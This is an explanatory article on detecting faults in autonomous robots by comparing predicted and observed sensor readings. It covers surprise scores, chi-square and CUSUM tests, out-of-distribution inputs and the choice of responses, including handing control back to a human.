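# Surprise as a sign of system health in autonomous robots: broken expectations, wrong models and when to hand control back

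## What a robot expects, and what it means for it to be surprised

An autonomous robot can check its own condition by predicting its sensor readings and comparing them with the actual readings. A large gap suggests that something is wrong with a sensor, the robot's body, its surroundings, or the software that made the prediction. Researchers in control engineering and robot planning worked on versions of this check in the early 1970s. Research continues, partly because deciding how to respond to a gap is much harder than detecting one.

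A small wheeled robot in a warehouse receives a command to drive 1.0 m straight toward a wall. Its software predicts that it will cover 1.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so about two drives in three should end within 10 cm of that distance. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the wall before and after the drive, and the difference is 0.7 m.

The robot's expectation is the prediction and its stated uncertainty. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted one, here −0.3 m. Surprise is any score of how badly an observation fits the expectation. It has to account for the uncertainty, because the same shortfall would mean little on loose gravel, where the standard deviation might be 0.5 m. In the warehouse the shortfall is three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy robot misses by at least that much, short or long, about once in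 370 drives. The surprise index, a score that several robotics groups use, is the probability, under the robot's model, of an observation less likely than the one received. It runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least), and for this drive it is about 0.003. The psychological words "expectation" and "surprise" here stand for numbers that a program computes.

A robot's expectations come from a world model. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) defines this as a probabilistic model of the robot, its dynamics and its environment, from which software can draw possible trajectories. The model may be a detailed simulator, a set of equations or a trained neural network. The warehouse robot needs only the number of wheel turns multiplied by the wheel's circumference, plus an estimate of the usual error.

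### Five explanations for one reading

At least five different states of affairs would produce the reading of 0.7 m.

- The rangefinder is faulty. The robot really moved 1.0 m, but the sensor's calibration has drifted and it now reads 30% short.
- A wheel is damaged. It has worked loose on its axle, so part of each turn moves nothing.
- The ground has changed. Someone has mopped the floor and the wheels slip.
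- The world model is wrong and always was. Perhaps an engineer entered the diameter of a larger wheel. Or the prediction is right on average and the standard deviation should have been 0.3 m, in which case 0.7 m is an unremarkable result.
- Nothing is wrong, and this was the one drive in 370.

The loose wheel, the wet floor and the wrong diameter are all cases of model mismatch, meaning that the robot and its surroundings behave differently from the world model. The residual is −0.3 m in every case, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is true.

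In control engineering, *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fault detection (whether something has happened) from isolation (where), estimation (how large the fault is and how it develops) and mitigation. Its definition of a residual is stricter than simple subtraction. A residual should stay near zero under ordinary disturbances and move away from zero only when there is a fault. Engineers cannot always achieve this, because some faults affect the measurements in nearly the same way as normal disturbances. Similarly, *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is generally hard to tell an extreme but legitimate event from an anomaly that the model explains badly.

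More evidence narrows down the possible causes. If the next five drives all measure close to 1.0 m, the rare event becomes the most likely explanation. If they all measure 0.7 m, the cause is persistent, but repetition alone cannot show whether the problem is in the sensor or the wheel. A camera that tracks marks on the floor can help distinguish the two. If the camera also shows 0.7 m, a drive on a dry stretch of floor would help to determine whether the mopping or the loose axle is responsible. Sheikhi and colleagues use the term "active diagnosis" for choosing inputs to expose a fault, and they consider it promising and underexplored.

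Another approach is to run several predictions side by side. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes a bank of filters, each built on a different hypothesis: no change, a particular failure, or the same failure at a different time. The software then compares how well each filter tracks the data. But an engineer has to write down the hypotheses beforehand, and if the true cause is missing, the closest hypothesis still ranks highest.

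### Alarms that come too often or too late

A runtime monitor is the program that checks the residuals while the robot works. It can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing is wrong, or it can be slow to detect a real change. The time from the change to the alarm is the detection delay. Reducing false alarms tends to lengthen this delay, and shortening the delay tends to cause more false alarms. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes the ideal detector as the one with the shortest possible delay.

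Suppose the warehouse monitor raises an alarm whenever a drive misses by more than 0.2 m. A healthy robot will then set it off about once in 22 drives, which on a busy day means an alarm every few minutes. Raising the limit to 0.3 m cuts that to one in 370, but a wheel that loosens gradually will go unnoticed for longer. One remedy is to judge many observations together, as Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2015) did for soccer robots in *Detecting and Correcting Model Anomalies in Subspaces of Robot Planning Domains*. The robot expects some passes to fail, so a single interception is weak evidence of a flaw in its model, but a run of failures in similar situations suggests there is one. The drawback is that the robot has to fail several times before the monitor can detect the flaw.

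### Six ways to respond

The robot can ignore the surprise, treat the sensor as unreliable, adapt its parameters, replan, switch to a fallback or hand back control. This list runs roughly from the mildest response to the one that gives up the most control. Each response is right for some of the causes above and harmful for others.

The robot can ignore the reading without harm if a rare event caused it, but ignoring it is a poor choice if a wheel is loose. If the robot tracks its position by adding up predicted distances, after ten more drives it will be 3 m from where its map puts it, and the wheel will be looser.

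A robot that treats its rangefinder as unreliable gives the readings less weight or switches to another source, such as a count of wheel turns. This is the correct repair when the rangefinder is drifting. When the wheels slip on a wet floor, however, the rangefinder is right and the wheel count is misleading, so the robot discards its only evidence of slipping.

Parameter adaptation changes numbers inside the model, such as friction or mass, while keeping the model's form. On the mopped floor, the robot could lower its estimate of distance per wheel turn by 30%, command 1.43 m whenever it needs to cover a metre, and arrive where it should. But if the rangefinder was at fault, the robot will travel 1.43 m toward the wall while the rangefinder, which reads 30% short, shows 1.0 m. The residual vanishes, but the robot is worse off than before because it now drives too far. Adaptation can also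 hide a damaged wheel by compensating for the looseness until the wheel comes off. Some mismatches are structural, meaning that no setting of the parameters can remove them. A wheel that grips on some turns and slips on others has no single slip value, so adaptation settles on an average that is wrong for most individual drives.

When a robot replans, it keeps its goal and looks for another way to reach it. This works well when the robot has learned something specific about its surroundings, for instance that an aisle is wet and a parallel one is dry. It helps little when the robot's model has the wrong wheel diameter, since the planner computes the new route with the same faulty number.

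A fallback is a preset safe action, such as stopping, that the robot takes without human help. It is useful because it needs no diagnosis. In a warehouse, stopping is usually the best response to a loose wheel or to a surprise that nobody can explain yet, and the robot can run more checks while it stands still. But a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. If every false alarm triggers the fallback, the robot also becomes useless for work.

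Hand-back is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from the robot to a person. A person may see the mop and bucket at once, but needs time to look and information that does not come from the faulty part. An operator who has only the rangefinder display will make the same mistake as the software. In the setting that Conlon and colleagues describe, a supervisor outside the disaster area has only a search-and-rescue robot's telemetry and video to decide whether to take manual control. Conlon and colleagues also consider good surprises, such as terrain that turns out easier than predicted, when the supervisor could reasonably give the robot more freedom.

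### Origins in control engineering and robot planning

Residual-based fault detection developed in control engineering. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, designed "detection filters" whose error signals indicate whether a failure is in a sensor, an effector (a device that applies force, such as a motor or thruster) or the dynamics of the system. He wanted the system to then restructure its own controls to stay stable. By the middle of the decade there was enough work for a review, *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), which covers both failure-sensitive filters and statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors. As Willsky later explained the basic method, a filter predicts the output on the assumption that nothing has changed, and the software subtracts the prediction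 from the actual output. The result should be small if the assumption holds.

Researchers in robot planning reached the same comparison from a different starting point and called it execution monitoring. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its environment must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), also from the Stanford Research Institute, described PLANEX1, a program for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Its world model was a list of logical statements about, for example, which doors were open. Fikes traced a task in which the list misplaces one box, omits another and records a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the omitted box, backs away, photographs it and adds it to the model, and PLANEX1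 runs the same action again. When the robot later finds the door closed, no remaining step of the plan can work, so the planner finds a route through two other doors. PLANEX1 also skips a push when the two boxes turn out to be side by side already.

Statements in PLANEX1 were true or false, so one contradiction was enough to show that an expectation had failed. Later systems had to handle uncertain expectations and a wider range of problems. Fernandez and Simmons (1998), in *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, arranged monitors in layers, with general ones to cover unanticipated situations and specific ones to react quickly to known problems. In goal-driven autonomy, summarized in *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018), the software explains the discrepancy between what it expected and what it observed before it chooses a new goal.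 Researchers still disagree about what a surprise score should measure. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) objects to measuring only deviations from a fixed model, since the system and its environment may be changing.

### Model quality as one part of self-assessment

A broader line of research asks whether a robot can assess its own competence for a task. An early version by Hutchins and colleagues relied on experts to assign confidence values by hand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) presents the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework as a way to have software generate the values instead, so that nobody has to score every possible scenario in advance. The fullest account comes from Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, who divide self-confidence into five factors. Applied to a warehouse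 robot with orders to take a pallet to the loading bay, they are:

- alignment with user intent: whether the software translated "the loading bay" into the place that the supervisor meant;
- model quality: whether the world model's predictions match what the sensors observe;
- solver quality: whether the planning program, with the computing time available, found a good route;
- expected outcome: how likely the robot is to arrive on time, even with a sound model and a good route;
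- past experience: how the robot fared on similar trips.

Surprise is direct evidence about the quality of a robot's model, but only indirect evidence about other aspects of its health. A robot that misread its orders can drive to the wrong bay with every residual close to zero. Conversely, a real mismatch may not matter. Losing 30 cm per metre is a serious problem for a robot that must dock with a charger, but a trivial one for a robot with plenty of time to cross an empty hall and a camera to guide it. Conlon and colleagues similarly object that monitoring a robot's "vitals" can show that performance has degraded but does not predict whether the task will fail.

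### Unfamiliar inputs and unconsidered situations

A robot can also meet something unfamiliar without any prediction failing. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data used to train or test a component. Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera and a network that recognizes floor types, trained on concrete and carpet. Images of artificial turf are OOD for that network even if the robot then drives exactly the 1.0 m it predicted. On wet concrete, the images can look ordinary while the residual is large. *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024) likewise distinguishes surprise, which requires a prediction about a specific moment, from novelty, which does not. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), checking for OOD inputs is vital to runtime monitoring but is only one part of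 it.

The distinction has become more important with learned policies, which are trained networks that turn sensor input into robot actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes that such policies will inevitably meet out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions outside the laboratory, where their behaviour becomes hard to predict. A learned policy does not have to predict the next sensor readings. Without a prediction there is no residual, so a monitor has to rely on other signs of trouble or use its own world model.

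An unconsidered situation is a condition that the designers neither modelled nor tested. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of an imaginary doughnut truck that must avoid a motorcycle gang. Its designers allowed for the gang's usual behaviour, but may not have considered how unusual weather would affect the roadside sensors that locate the gang. Checking every such assumption while the truck drives is impractical, because there are far too many and nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. Surprise can reveal some of these failures, since a violated assumption often makes a prediction wrong, even if nobody had thought of that assumption. But this only works if the violation affects something the robot both predicts and measures. If a worker puts open tins of paint on the warehouse robot, it can spill them all while driving the expected 1.0 m to the centimetre, and it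 will register no surprise if it tracks only the distance.

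## Theory: measuring the gap between prediction and observation

The warehouse robot's shortfall is easy to judge by hand because there is only one number and one stated uncertainty. Most robots compare many readings at once, several times a second, and the errors in those readings often rise and fall together. Engineers need a single score whose behaviour on a healthy robot they can work out in advance, so that they can set an alarm threshold and know how many false alarms to expect.

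### A chi-square test for the residual

A Kalman filter is a program that estimates something a robot cannot measure perfectly, such as its position, by repeating two steps. It predicts the next state from a model of how the robot moves, then corrects the prediction with the next measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated error. The filter computes the residual, also called the innovation, between these steps, when it has a prediction and a new measurement but has not yet combined them.

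In the warehouse example, the robot measures only one number. Suppose the motion model contributes a standard deviation of 0.08 m and the rangefinder 0.06 m. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so the total variance is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01 m². Its square root is the robot's stated uncertainty of 0.1 m. The residual of −0.3 m is therefore −3 standard deviations, which squares to 9.

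With several measurements the residual is a vector, and its entries may be related. If the robot tilts, for example, two rangefinders may both read long. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the general calculation. The filter predicts a state x̂ with an error covariance P, a matrix that records how large each error usually is and how pairs of errors vary together. A matrix H converts the state into expected readings, and R is the covariance of the sensor noise. For a new reading z:

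- the residual is r = z − Hx̂;
- its covariance is S = HPHᵀ + R;
- the normalized squared residual is q = rᵀS⁻¹r.

With one measurement, q is just r²/S, or 0.09/0.01 = 9 for the short drive.

To find how q behaves on a healthy robot, we factor S into LLᵀ and define u = L⁻¹r. The covariance of u is then L⁻¹S(L⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so the entries of u are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Substituting r = Lu into the formula for q gives q = u₁² + u₂² + … + uₘ². If the errors are Gaussian (normally distributed), the entries of u are also independent standard normal variables, so q has a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. Its mean is m and its variance is 2m.

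With one measured number, a healthy robot's q exceeds a threshold of 3.84 on 5% of readings and a threshold of 9 on 0.27%. With six, q exceeds 9 on about 17% of readings, so a score of 9 is unremarkable.

According to Or, the result assumes that the filter's models are correct, the noise is Gaussian with zero mean and no correlation over time, and the stated covariances match the true ones. A persistently high q is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it does not identify which one. The test also has the practical advantage of using only the observations, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes. To check the filter's position estimate itself, an engineer would need the true position, which is available only in simulation or from an external reference system.

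### The surprise index

The surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It comes from Habbema's (1976) work on medical diagnosis. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, proposed it for autonomous systems.

The raw probability of an observation depends on how much the model describes, though it would be simpler to use than the index. Zagorecki and colleagues give the example of two correct models of a fair coin. Five heads in a row has probability 1/32 under a model of five tosses, while twenty heads has a probability of about one in a million under a model of twenty. The index is 0 in both cases, because no sequence of fair tosses is less probable than any other. But 0 is supposed to mean "most surprising", and here every possible outcome scores 0. Counting equally probable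 outcomes as well would change the score to 1. Gaussian models avoid the problem because exact ties have probability zero.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. A model with 30 yes-or-no readings has about a billion possible observations to rank. Zagorecki and colleagues therefore estimate the index from random samples. Ratheesh and colleagues found an exact formula for the case in which all the readings jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The density of a Gaussian falls steadily as q increases, so the less probable observations are exactly the ones with a larger q. Their total probability is the upper tail of the chi-square distribution:

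surprise index = 1 − F(q),

where F is the cumulative chi-square probability for m degrees of freedom. For the 0.7 m reading, q is 9, m is 1 and the index is 0.0027. Ratheesh and colleagues checked the formula against a brute-force calculation for a simulated position sensor, and the two agreed well.

The index and the chi-square test therefore carry the same information. The index is convenient because its scale stays the same however many readings go into it. The formula also works for a whole sequence of readings, which the software stacks into one long vector. But the covariance matrix grows with the sequence, and Ratheesh and colleagues warn that inverting it may be infeasible for large systems or long periods. With a linear Gaussian model, the software can avoid this inversion because the q of the whole sequence equals the sum of the q values that a Kalman filter computes one reading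 at a time.

An index of 0.0027 is fairly strong evidence if the robot makes one drive every few minutes. But a monitor that applies the same threshold ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, and a healthy robot will set off about 97 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one, the engineer has to raise the threshold from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations. These figures depend on the far tails of the Gaussian distribution, so a sensor that occasionally produces wild readings will cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. The choice of threshold matters just as much when a low index triggers a new assessment of the task instead of an alarm, as in the event-triggered method of Conlon and colleagues.

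### When too little is surprising

Ratheesh and colleagues tested the index on a simulated spacecraft in a halo orbit, an unstable loop in the Sun–Earth system that needs regular small corrections, known as station-keeping. In one experiment, the spacecraft followed its reference path exactly and only sensor quality varied. They ran the simulation 100 times with the true noise covariance at each of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the modelled value. At each moment, the index covered all the readings since the start. With the correct model, its mean over the runs was 0.5. The index fell to 0 when the sensor was worse than modelled and soon rose to 1 when it was better.

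Under a correct model the index averages 0.5, but it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single healthy run may well give 0.1 or 0.9. The index rises to 1 when many slightly small residuals add up. Each reading has six numbers (position and velocity), so 20 readings give 120 degrees of freedom, and q should be about 120 with a standard deviation of 15.5. If the true noise variance is half the modelled one, and sensor noise dominates the uncertainty, q will be near 60. That is almost four standard deviations too low, although no single reading would look unusual.

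In a further experiment, a learned policy chose 15 corrections per orbit. Ratheesh and colleagues started the spacecraft from positions with 1, 3 or 5 times the initial covariance used in training, again with 100 runs each. The mean index stayed near 0.5 while the spacecraft kept to its orbit, then dropped when the paths began to diverge. This happened earlier when the initial uncertainty was greater. In one run the index was above 0.8 for most of the orbit, then fell sharply as the spacecraft drifted away at the end. A high cumulative index is therefore a poor predictor of the next few minutes. All of this was simulated, with known noise and a reliable reference orbit.

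A model that overstates its uncertainty can hide faults, as the results for the better-than-modelled sensor imply. Suppose the warehouse robot's model assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 m when the real errors are about 0.1 m. The drive of 0.7 m is now only one standard deviation short. Its q is 1 and its index is 0.32, so no sensible threshold would flag it. An engineer can easily cause this problem by raising the noise setting until false alarms stop.

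The excess uncertainty can still be detected, because the healthy drives fit the predictions too well. Ten of them should give a total q of about 10, but this robot's total will be about 1.1. If the model were correct, a total that low would occur less than once in a thousand sets of ten drives. A lasting lack of surprise is therefore also a sign of mismatch. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), on the tuning of Kalman filters, gives the chi-square test a lower limit as well as an upper one and calls a filter below the lower limit "pessimistic". *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average q by the number of measurements, so a consistent filter scores close to 1. A higher value means that the filter is overconfident or its estimates are biased. For 100 drives with one measurement each, 95% of healthy averages fall between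 about 0.74 and 1.30.

A low average can also come from the software that processes the readings. Many tracking systems use a gate, which discards any measurement whose q is above a limit as a presumed outlier. As Or shows, the remaining measurements no longer follow the chi-square distribution, even when every model is perfect. If each measurement is a single number and the gate rejects 5% of healthy readings, the average q of the rest is 0.76 instead of 1. A program that adjusts its noise settings to match the residuals will then underestimate the sensor noise, which narrows the gate and causes it to reject more good readings. To correct this, Or compares the average with the value expected after gating. In his tracking simulation, this kept the estimated noise close to the truth, while the uncorrected method gave a biased estimate. For health monitoring, the simplest precaution is to compute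 q before the gate, because the discarded readings may be the ones that reveal the fault.

### Three families of surprise score

The chi-square test is one of many ways to turn a gap into a number. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, analysed 18 definitions, mostly from research on the brain. They sorted them by how each one uses the observer's belief, meaning a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of its world model. There are three families:

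- Probability of the observation. The standard example is Shannon surprise, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to the observation y. Using natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.
- Distance from a point prediction, such as the squared error (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the predicted value.
- Change in belief. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the belief before the observation and the belief after it.

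Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that some of these scores are interchangeable under certain conditions, in the sense that one always rises when another does. Squared error and Shannon surprise are interchangeable for Gaussian predictions that all have the same variance. They stop agreeing when the uncertainty changes, as it does when the warehouse robot moves from concrete (standard deviation 0.1 m) to gravel (0.5 m):

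| Drive, with 1.0 m predicted | Squared error (m²) | Shannon surprise (nats) | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, 0.70 m | 0.09 | 3.1 | 0.0027 |
| Gravel, 0.70 m | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Concrete, 0.85 m | 0.02 | −0.3 | 0.13 |
| Gravel, 1.00 m | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Squared error is the same for both 0.7 m drives, although only the one on concrete is unusual. Shannon surprise separates them, but it is higher for a perfect prediction on gravel than for a miss of 1.5 standard deviations on concrete, because every individual outcome is improbable when the prediction is vague. (The negative value is possible because a probability density can be greater than 1.) *Mutual Information Surprise* makes the same objection with a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Every landing point has a tiny probability, but an observer learns nothing from where the dart lands.

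The Residual Information score avoids this by subtracting the Shannon surprise of the most likely outcome from that of the observed one. Every dartboard throw then scores zero. For a Gaussian prediction the result is exactly q/2, or 4.5 nats for the short drive on concrete, so the normalized squared residual already includes the correction. *Mutual Information Surprise* objects that finding the most likely outcome assumes an all-knowing oracle. This matters less for a robot with an explicit world model, because the calculation needs only the peak of the model's own prediction.

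Bayesian surprise depends on how much the robot has already learned. Suppose a robot estimates from past drives that it travels 1.0 m on average per commanded metre, and each drive has a random error of 0.1 m. A reading of 0.7 m after ten drives shifts this belief by about 0.37 nats. After 1,000 drives, the same reading shifts it by only 0.0045 nats, while q is still about 9. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes this as growing "stubborn". This is a serious weakness for health monitoring, because a robot with a long, uneventful history would barely react when a wheel came loose.

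One remedy is to use a model that allows for sudden change. Bayes Factor surprise, which Modirshanechi and colleagues place in the probability family, divides the probability of the observation under a fresh, untrained belief by its probability under the current belief. Suppose something in the warehouse changes on one drive in 100, and any distance from 0 to 2 m is equally likely after a change. The reading of 0.7 m is then about 11 times as probable under the fresh belief. Combined with the starting probability of 1%, this gives a 10% chance that something has changed. A reading three standard deviations out is therefore far from proof, and the robot should mostly keep its old estimate until it has more data.

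*Mutual Information Surprise* also criticizes the Shannon and Bayesian families for judging one observation at a time and for having a threshold on only one side. Its own score tracks whether the robot's inputs become more or less informative about its outputs over a batch of readings, with an upper and a lower limit. The criticism is fair for a monitor that looks only for single large residuals, but a two-sided test on the average q already addresses both points to some extent. The paper itself reports that Shannon and Bayesian surprise often behave alike in practice.

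### Where the scores disagree on the road

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applied four measures of surprise to two events recorded by cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo. In one, a vehicle suddenly cut in front of its neighbour. In the other, a vehicle braked hard midway through a right turn and the one behind had to respond. A trained network predicted where nearby vehicles would be over the next few seconds, as a probability distribution over positions.

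Two scores, Shannon surprise and Residual Information, compared a vehicle's actual position with a prediction made one second earlier. Shannon surprise has two problems that Residual Information avoids. It never settled at zero, most visibly in the braking event, because even the most likely position scores above zero. It also requires the software to divide the road into bins, and the score depends on their size. Halving the bin size roughly halves the probability of each bin, which adds about 0.7 nats to every score.

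The other two scores compared a prediction from two seconds earlier with a new prediction for the same future moment. This can give an earlier warning. When a driver brakes hard, the car is at first almost where the model expected it, so a score based on current position stays low. But the new prediction of where the car will be a moment later already differs greatly from the old one.

Bayesian surprise, one of these belief-change scores, also responds to events that are informative but unsurprising. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a car on a highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal. Either outcome narrows the belief from two possibilities to one and so raises Bayesian surprise, although neither would surprise another driver. Their score, Antithesis, counts a change in belief only for outcomes that were previously less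 likely than average and have become more likely. It stays at zero in the turn-signal case but peaks clearly for the driver who suddenly brakes in the turn.

These examples show that the scores can differ, but not which one makes the best alarm. The researchers chose only two events, both because they were surprising, so the results contain no false-alarm rate. The scores also depend on their settings. Antithesis had lower peaks when the earlier prediction was more recent, while looking further ahead had no clear pattern of effects. The surprise here also concerns other drivers. Even a robotaxi in perfect condition should have a high surprise score when someone cuts in, so a monitor of the car's own health would have to separate such events from errors in its sensors or controls.

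### Adding up evidence over time

A wheel that loosens gradually will produce many small residuals in the same direction, but it may never produce one of three standard deviations. The usual way to add up these small residuals is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately and ignores earlier ones.

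CUSUM needs two distributions for the readings: f₀ for a healthy robot and f₁ for a faulty one. Each reading x contributes the log-likelihood ratio ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive when the reading fits the fault better. The test keeps a running total W and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

Without the reset, evidence of health would accumulate over a long period of normal operation and delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b.

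Suppose the fault makes the robot fall short by one standard deviation on average. If u is a drive's shortfall in standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is u − 0.5. A drive of 0.7 m (u = 3) raises W from 0 to 2.5. Drives of 0.9 m, 1.0 m and 0.8 m then take it to 3.0, 2.5 and 4.0. On average, W falls by 0.5 per drive while the robot is healthy, apart from the resets at zero, and rises by 0.5 per drive once the fault is present.

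The average rise per reading after the change is the KL divergence of f₁ from f₀, here 0.5 nats. For an average of one false alarm per million steps, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The expected detection delay is therefore about

ln(1,000,000)/0.5 ≈ 28 steps.

At ten checks a second, this detection delay is under three seconds, with a false alarm roughly every 28 hours. A single-reading test with the same false-alarm rate raises an alarm only when a reading falls short by at least 4.75 standard deviations. With this fault, that takes about 11,500 readings on average, or 19 minutes.

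Because of the logarithm, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Cutting them by a factor of ten adds fewer than five steps, and going from one per million steps to one per billion raises the delay from 28 steps to 41. Smaller faults take much longer to detect, because the KL divergence depends on the square of the shift. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the delay for one false alarm per million steps grows from 28 steps to about 2,800. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one simulated run that has a shift of this size at step 500, too small to notice in a plot of the data. CUSUM detected it 60 steps later with a threshold of 2, while a threshold of 1 caused a false alarm at step 112.

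Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no other test can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts this result in a review of his work. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language models, gives an intuitive explanation. Each observation after the change supplies a fixed average amount of evidence, and the false-alarm limit determines how much evidence must accumulate. The simple formula for the delay is an approximation, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) cautions that, for a related Bayesian test, it may be inaccurate when false alarms are fairly common.

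The larger difficulty in robotics is that nobody knows f₁ in advance. If a CUSUM is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, a shift of less than half that size doesn't raise its total on average. If the robot falls short by 0.4 standard deviations, the average contribution is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per drive, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. Overshooting also lowers this total, so engineers need a second total to detect shifts in that direction. The guarantees also assume independent readings. If the same bump in the floor disturbs ten successive readings, the test counts one piece of evidence ten times.

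### Several quantities at once

A robot may compute a separate surprise index for its position, its heading and its battery charge, and raise an alarm if any of them is below 0.05. When the robot is healthy, each index is below 0.05 on 5% of checks. If the three indices are independent, the probability of a false alarm on a given check is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 20 independent indices, it is about 64%.

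Engineers can restore the 5% rate for three quantities by lowering the threshold for each to about 0.017. They can also combine all the quantities into a single q, which accounts for correlation between them. But a combined score makes a fault that affects only one quantity harder to detect. If one residual is three standard deviations from its mean and the others are typical, the combined index is about 0.012 for three quantities and 0.11 for twenty. Separate indices also help with diagnosis by showing which quantity is abnormal.

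### Faults that leave no residual

A fault that leaves the measured readings as predicted affects none of these scores, as with the spilled paint. Two faults can also cancel each other. If the wheels slip so that the robot covers only 0.9 m, and the rangefinder has drifted to read one-ninth too long, the rangefinder will show the predicted 1.0 m. Tampered data that agree with the model's predictions also cause no surprise.

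The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines a fault as detectable if some filter can produce a non-zero residual for it whatever the control inputs and disturbances. Strong detectability also requires a lasting fault to produce a lasting residual. Without it, the residual may appear briefly and vanish while the fault remains. Suppose the warehouse rangefinder develops a constant offset of 0.2 m halfway through a drive. The robot calculates the distance driven from the difference between its readings before and after, so its result for that drive will be wrong by 0.2 m. On every later drive the offset is in both readings and cancels out. If the monitor treats the one bad drive as a rare event, this residual will not reveal the fault again.

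Whether a fault shows can also depend on what the robot is doing. For example, a worn brake has no observable effect until the robot brakes. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) shows mathematically that the control input changes the fault's effect and may also raise the threshold that the residual must cross. A stronger command therefore does not always make a fault easier to detect.

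Feedback control can also hide a fault. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect and makes it harder to detect. If a wheel motor loses a fifth of its power, the speed controller raises the voltage until the robot is back at its set speed, and a monitor that predicts only speed will soon detect no fault. The extra voltage still reveals the fault if the monitor predicts how much voltage the motor should need. Once the controller reaches its maximum voltage, it can no longer compensate and the speed residual returns, but by then the robot has no power in reserve.

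## Theory: how a broken expectation differs from an unfamiliar input

A residual measures how well the robot's world model fits what just happened. Many monitors for robots with trained networks measure something else, namely how far an input is from the training data. The person who sent the robot out mostly wants to know whether it will finish the job. That makes three separate questions:

- Is this input unlike the training data?
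- Did the world respond as the robot predicted?
- Will the task fail?

All eight combinations of answers are possible. The table gives an example of each for a warehouse robot whose world model predicts only the robot's own movement.

| Input | Predicted movement | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Correct | An ordinary delivery on dry concrete | The robot misreads its orders and drives to the wrong bay |
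| Familiar | Wrong | A worn wheel shortens each drive along a familiar corridor, but the robot has time to spare | With the same worn wheel, the robot stops short of its charger and the battery runs out |
| Unfamiliar | Correct | The corridor has new wallpaper | The camera network mistakes an unfamiliar drum of solvent for a water barrel, and the robot takes it to the canteen |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Sawdust on the floor slows the robot, which still arrives on time | The robot skids on a pool of oil, which its camera network has never seen, and hits a rack |

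An input check can distinguish the familiar rows from the unfamiliar ones, and a residual check can distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, but neither can distinguish success from failure. If the world model also covered the load's weight, though, the solvent drum might produce a residual as soon as the robot lifted it.

### When each alarm can sound

An input check can raise an alarm before the robot acts. If the camera sees the floor 3 m ahead and the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, a check on the image can give six seconds' warning of an unfamiliar surface. A residual check has to wait until the robot has driven on the surface, which takes another two seconds if the check needs 1 m of driving. But if the surface looks ordinary, the residual may be the only warning.

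Predicting several steps ahead narrows this difference. The software can use the world model to forecast the next ten seconds and examine that forecast immediately. It might look for a collision, or repeat the forecast with slightly different models and see whether the results disagree. It can also compare an old forecast with a new one for the same future moment, as Dinparastdjadid and colleagues did with traffic.

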